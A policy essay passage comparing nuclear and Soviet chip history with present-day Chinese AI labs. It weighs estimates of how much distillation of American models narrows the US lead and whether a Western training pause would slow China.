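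Citing the chip case in favour of a pause is a problem because the case describes a follower that cannot catch a leader that keeps advancing, and a pause would stop the leader from advancing. The case can still support the claim that labs which have only copied will stall when they reach the frontier. Whether Chinese labs are in that position depends on how much original work they do, and they already do far more than the order to copy chips one-for-one allowed.

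The bomb cases fit a pause better in this respect, but a bomb is an unusually easy target to reach, because it either works or doesn't, and a country with one working design has most of what it wants. Even then, a successful first test didn't mean a country had caught up. In Holloway's account, the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one in the mid-1950s. By the mid-1980s the Soviets had about 40,000 of the world's 70,000 nuclear weapons, after deciding in the 1960s to match American numbers. They did this by building more weapons, which doesn't require ideas that the leader lacks. A Chinese lab would need such ideas, or a lot more compute, to pass a paused American frontier.

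The end of Soviet aid in 1960 wasn't a pause either, because the Soviets and the Americans went on developing weapons while China worked alone. It was closer to what American companies attempted in the autumn of 2026, when they made their models harder to copy while continuing to develop new ones.

### Blueprints, outputs and materials

Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of how the bomb was built. Distillation gives a lab examples of what a model does, but little information about how its makers produced it. Published papers and engineers who change jobs provide information closer to what Fuchs supplied. Collecting fallout is somewhat more like distillation, since both are ways of trying to learn from the finished product, but Holloway thinks the Soviets learned from fallout only that a thermonuclear explosion had happened. Model outputs are much more useful than fallout, because a lab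 can train on them directly.

The Soviets could not use a stolen design until they had produced plutonium, which is why they needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb. The equivalent step for a language model is the final training run, which takes a few months on chips the lab already has. Copying therefore works faster in AI than it did for bombs, so it is harder to infer from the bomb cases how much time copying saves in AI.

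Uranium and compute both limited a follower that already had the knowledge. The American attempt to control uranium failed because uranium turned out to be common. But a country short of chips has to build an industry that only a few companies in the world have mastered, and the leading companies keep improving. Chinese labs are therefore limited by their dependence on hardware that China finds as hard to reproduce as the Soviets found microchips.

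If that is right, a pause in training would help Chinese labs only as far as their chips allow. China's chipmakers would have a fixed target only if American companies also stopped improving chips, and hardly anyone proposing an AI pause suggests they should.

### State programmes and commercial labs

Stalin called the atomic bomb "Problem Number One" and told Kurchatov not to spare expense, although the country had just lost some 26 million people in the war. Labour camps supplied part of the workforce. Mao's government asked every sector of the economy to support its nuclear programme. No Chinese AI company has that kind of backing, and most have to earn money. A company that needs customers this year has more reason to copy the leading company's latest product than to spend years on something better. This is one reason ByteDance's ban on distilling rivals' models is unusual.

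A Western pause could change the Chinese government's interest in AI. The Soviet leadership ignored good intelligence about the atomic bomb until Hiroshima, then changed course within two weeks, and it started on the hydrogen bomb within weeks of Truman's announcement. If Western governments announced a pause because AI had become too powerful to build safely, Beijing might take AI more seriously as a result, or it might equally share the worry. Beria's reaction to the British report is a reason for concern about the first possibility, since he assumed that valuable information from a rival must be a trick.

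The devices in the embassy typewriters suggest that a determined state can also work around a weakness in its industry when it needs only small quantities. A government that cared enough about one frontier model could gather the best available chips for it and leave ordinary users with too few. That would help more with the final training run than with the experiments before it.

### Who draws on these histories

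AI Under Heaven uses the Soviet chip case to argue that Chinese labs are trapped in imitation, so an American slowdown would do little harm. It also says that the labs aren't copying one-for-one and have made important innovations, though mostly for products that imitate American ones. Both qualifications weaken the comparison, and so does the newsletter's reliance on Chinese labs continuing to copy after the supply of new models has stopped.

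Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades, uses the bomb comparison for nearly the opposite purpose. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* he points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and argues that no lead in AI could be permanent either. He thinks an AI monopoly would be even harder to keep, because software and know-how are much harder to guard than fissile material. He wants the United States to spend less effort on racing and on denying chips to China, and more on putting AI to use and talking to Beijing, but he does not conclude that it should pause.

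Graylin also doubts that most Chinese progress comes from copying, since China publishes more than 40% of the world's AI papers and trains about half of the world's AI researchers. Those figures are better evidence of capacity than of independence, because researchers can write papers about methods that someone else discovered. The four years he cites are the time between the first American and first Soviet tests. The Soviet Union caught up that quickly partly because of espionage and a huge state programme, and the American lead in number of weapons lasted far longer than the monopoly.

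Miller thinks export controls slowed the Soviet Union less than people suppose, yet calls them potentially devastating against China, and Flamm asks what changed. One possible answer is that chipmaking now depends on a handful of suppliers, which makes it easier to cut a country off. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* argues that the way China organises research might do more to preserve the American lead than any restriction on exports. It says that China has problems like the Soviet Union's, which hinder it both in inventing technology and in absorbing what it imports.

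That diagnosis fits the CIA's description of Soviet computing, with its quotas and timid managers, much better than it fits private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Graylin says these companies compete with one another for survival, and that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025.

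## What specialists and Chinese lab leaders conclude

Specialists on Chinese AI disagree about how much copying is worth, and they have only chip counts, benchmark scores and a few small experiments to go on. Historians can check claims about what espionage was worth to the Soviet Union against archives.

### What copying is worth in months

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), whose reasoning ChinaTalk explains. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute, IFP expects that advantage to give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then uses the limited experimental evidence, such as DeepSeek's small models trained on R1's output, to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

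A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings. On IFP's figures, each doubling is worth three and a quarter months, and distillation is worth two doublings, or four times the compute. This agrees with the guess by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and so narrows the gap without closing it. But both estimates rely on the same R1 experiments, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to, and Ho calls the evidence patchy.

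IFP's answer also depends on how many months of progress a given amount of compute yields. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that a tenfold compute advantage equals one to two years of progress. Applying his rate to a sixteenfold advantage gives a much wider range.

| Assumption | Lead expected from 16 times the compute | Actual lead | Months left to explain |
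|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's rate | 13 months | 7 months | 6 |
| IFP's rate, counting unreleased American models | 13 months | 9 months | 4 |
| Alexander, tenfold worth one year | 14 months | 7 months | 7 |
| Alexander, tenfold worth two years | 29 months | 7 months | 22 |

The last column covers everything that brings Chinese models closer to American ones than their chips would lead us to expect, including good engineering. ChinaTalk credits nearly all of it to copying, because it shares Ho's doubt that labs with few chips find better methods faster. The second row uses ChinaTalk's view that American labs are about two months further ahead than their released models suggest. If chips determine the total, as IFP assumes, a longer lead means less of it can be attributed to copying.

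Saif Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. He starts from a lag of three to six months, which implies a gap of up to a year. Hindustan Times does not explain how he reached this estimate. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the independent researcher Gavin Leech shared a rough estimate of how much different factors had contributed to the model. MTS Live reported it without knowing how confident Leech was, and called for a proper measure of how much each foreign release draws on American models.

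Such a measure would help only if it separated what a pause would stop from what it wouldn't. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from America. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, training tasks bought from American suppliers, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. A pause would cut off new models to distil, but not the chips or the researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, but much of the help it has in mind is chips. So even if a large share of Chinese capability comes from America, a pause could slow China only a fairly small amount.

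### Specialists who think America could slow down alone

The journalists behind the water-skier comparison think China might not overtake America even if America slows down, and the newsletter AI Under Heaven reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese market. Chinese labs usually release an equivalent four to six months after an American launch. Copying is the quickest way to beat a domestic competitor to a new product, and it lets others take the risk of trying an idea first. The newsletter expects America to stay ahead as long as Chinese labs face this competition at home and Beijing approves of copying.

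The pressure might have a different effect during a pause. Once Chinese labs had matched the last American model, they would have no newer one to imitate but would still be competing with each other. The first lab to surpass it would have the best model in the world to sell.

MTS Live takes a tentative position. Its writer doesn't favour an immediate global slowdown but wants the means to slow down ready in advance. If measurements showed that Chinese AI depends heavily on American models, the writer thinks American action alone might be "nearly as effective—but much faster" compared with a global agreement.

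ChinaTalk makes the most detailed case, concluding that a compute cap would shrink American labs' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases would probably preserve the lead. It argues that losing a large share of compute would set labs back less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Alexander thinks that safety rules of the kind now under discussion would raise training costs by 1–2%, which at IFP's rate comes to about three days of progress. At the same rate, halving American labs' compute would eventually set them back about three months, and cutting it by three quarters would set them back six and a half, erasing nearly all of their measured lead unless Chinese labs also slowed.

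The catch-up model supports ChinaTalk's view of delayed releases. Suppose American labs keep improving by 15 points a year but start releasing each model six months later, and a follower 7.5 points behind can copy only released models. No new models appear for the first six months. In that time, a follower that would improve by 7.5 points a year without copying gets within 1.6 points of the released models. But the unreleased frontier has moved another 7.5 points, so the real gap is 9.1 points, and it grows towards 15 after releases resume. A follower that keeps pace without copying stays 7.5 points behind throughout. The real lead never shrinks in this model, although Chinese models would look nearly level to customers, investors and politicians for a while.

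### Specialists who expect Chinese labs to keep going

Beren argues that losing access to American models would not severely hamper Chinese labs. In his view, American labs also learn by imitation, but they pay human experts to write worked examples. Chinese labs copy the resulting models because that is far cheaper, and his own company prefers to do the same. He thinks China has plenty of experts who could write such examples if labs needed them, though he says he doesn't know the Chinese data industry well.

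Beren also thinks that distilled text mainly gets a model started, and the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check. A lab without a teacher model can ask its own model each question many times, keep the correct answers, fine-tune on them and repeat. He concedes that this takes more compute. That is a serious drawback for Chinese labs, because compute is what they lack most.

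He says the hardest part of RL is building reliable checkers and varied tasks that a model can't pass by cheating, and that labs have to do this themselves. But Chinese labs can buy such tasks from American suppliers, and Alibaba has used Claude to help build its own. A long pause would reduce the supply of new tasks and of better models to help write them.

Lambert expects distillation's share of a model's final ability to keep shrinking. He thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence Kimi K3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 as a teacher. Moonshot released K3 five weeks after Fable 5, which supports his view on K3 and counts against the White House's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's latest model. He also says the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a lab may not need Claude or GPT.

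Beren and Lambert both answer the claim that Chinese labs would stall without American text. Neither estimates how fast the labs would improve if they also had no leader to show which methods work at large scale.

Jeffrey Ding helped write the 2023 article that compared Chinese labs to a cyclist in a slipstream. In May 2026, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he listed Chinese dependence on large-scale distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. In support, he cites Lambert on the harm that loosely worded rules could do to American developers, and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. Neither bears on how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. His stronger argument is that technologies like AI take decades to change economies and armies. If he is right, having or losing a lead of a few months matters much less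 than either side assumes.

### Reports of delays at Chinese labs

In late November 2026 Reuters reported the first delays that people close to Chinese labs blamed partly on the new defences against distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source said the release was delayed partly because the safeguards were becoming more effective. They had also slowed Moonshot.

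This is the most direct evidence so far that losing access to American models delays Chinese ones, but it comes from a few anonymous people, and staff at a lab whose model is late may find it easier to blame outside causes. In the same week, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Zhipu AI was still improving by its own means while the larger model was delayed.

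Access to chips may matter more than distillation. Moonshot rents most of its computing abroad, and a person who knows its operations said that losing all access to it could stretch the usual six months between major releases to 12 or more. The same person thought Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. IFP thinks distillation is also worth about six months, but a Western pause in training would not cause the delay from lost computing.

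Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that labs feel defences against distillation sooner than limits on rented chips, because the defences affect the later training used for updates, while the chip limits affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

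### Chinese lab leaders on following and leading

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves that "China will forever be a follower" unless it closes the gap between originality and imitation, according to AI Under Heaven. The interview took place six months before R1 made his company famous. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

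CNAS takes Wang's remark as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation, and adds that the firms involved would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't working. That is a good argument that copying helps them. But Wang was urging companies to change, which makes sense only if he thinks they can. Wang, Liang and ByteDance's Zhang Yiming were all worried about trailing a leader that keeps advancing, and nobody asked them what would happen if that leader stopped.

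At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," according to TheWhiteBox. It also reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of beating OpenAI at "20% or less". Tang later sounded more confident. After Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

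The two remarks are compatible, because a lab can quickly match an existing model while the newest American work pulls further ahead. Tang has since said that Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing the underlying principles, and that the country must work on the "intelligence ceiling". A Chinese lab would have to do that work alone during a long pause.

Executives at the largest companies complain about a shortage of chips. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. They don't mention American models, but this is weak evidence that they don't need them, because admitting to copying could invite sanctions and complaining about chips carries no such risk.

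The Communist Party seems less worried about imitation than the lab leaders. On 1 August its theoretical magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI open to the world. AI Under Heaven sees this as contradicting Beijing's goal of technological self-reliance, unless the plan is to depend on others now to become independent later.

### What Anthropic's plan would mean for a pause

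Anthropic argued in its *2028* paper in May that Chinese labs stay close to American ones through talent, distillation, and smuggled or rented chips. It asked Washington to cut off the distillation and the chips, which it thought might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It presented that lead as a way to set global rules and bargain with Beijing, and warned that companies in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety work.

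The same lead would give American labs time to pause. The table uses the catch-up model to show how long a follower would take to reach a leader that has stopped advancing. It assumes that Anthropic's plan ends copying completely.

| Lead when the pause starts | Copying | Follower's own rate 3 points a year | Follower's own rate 7.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points (6 months) | continues | 1 year | 8 months |
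| 15 points (12 months) | blocked | 5 years | 2 years |
| 30 points (24 months) | blocked | 10 years | 4 years |

These times are overestimates, because nobody can block published papers, job changes or the models that labs have already copied. The larger leads would also take time to develop. If copying were blocked, a follower progressing at a rate of 7.5 on its own would fall a year behind after one year and two years behind after three.

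Under Anthropic's plan, a pause is safer for America because the size of its lead and China's shortage of chips would protect that lead. The separate argument that a pause would also slow Chinese labs assumes that they will go on depending on American models. Blocking distillation would end much of that dependence, so a Western pause would then take little away from them. A case for a pause therefore can't rely on both the present dependence and a successful block on distillation.

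Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four months after the paper came out. Ding quotes a 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. Someone who believes that would want a large lead before slowing down. Qi, in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts as saying that the American camps for and against a slowdown both aim to contain China.

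### Would a pause make rivals more inventive?

Some critics of restrictions argue that depriving Chinese labs of chips or American models forces them to become more original. Ho partly agrees, since scarcity pushes labs towards riskier designs.

Alexander rejects the argument as it applies to chips. Researchers in both countries already look for savings as hard as they can, he writes, and Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones once analysts count the chips properly. He reports that people who believe in the benefits of scarcity drop the argument when he asks whether America should toughen its own labs the same way, with rules a hundred times stricter.

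Those are good replies to the idea that hardship makes people cleverer or more diligent. They don't apply to the more modest claim that a lab moves people from copying to research when copying stops being worthwhile, as the catch-up model predicts once the gap has narrowed. A pause that ended before then would do little to make Chinese labs more inventive.

Smaller Chinese labs might not have the money for original research. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu AI are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise funds. Investors who will fund a cheap equivalent of Claude may be less willing to fund two years of experiments. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income, so original work during a pause would probably come mainly from them or from labs the state decided to support.

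### Copying a model that can improve itself

AI Under Heaven raises the possibility that Chinese labs could distil an American system capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Beijing would then never have to learn from America again. CNAS makes the milder argument that each generation of models Chinese labs distil gives them lasting gains, just as AI is starting to speed up research engineering. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

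Chinese labs may be well placed to copy the relevant skill. ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work, and that coding is where Chinese labs have drawn most on American models and come closest to them. Coding ability is also hard to protect, because even if a company hides its model's reasoning, a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs. A lab can then check the resulting code automatically.

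Yet self-improvement would require more than a copied model. Researchers at Chinese labs told *Economist* journalists that it might depend on sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have built. A shortage of chips would also slow self-improvement. Even if a copied model designed experiments perfectly, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute would take much longer to run them.

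During a pause, a Chinese lab with a copy of a capable research model could still use it to speed up its own progress. The danger depends on what American companies have released when the pause begins. If no one had sold such a model by then, Chinese labs would have to build one themselves. If someone had, they could keep copying its research skills for as long as it stayed on sale, and would keep whatever they had already collected.
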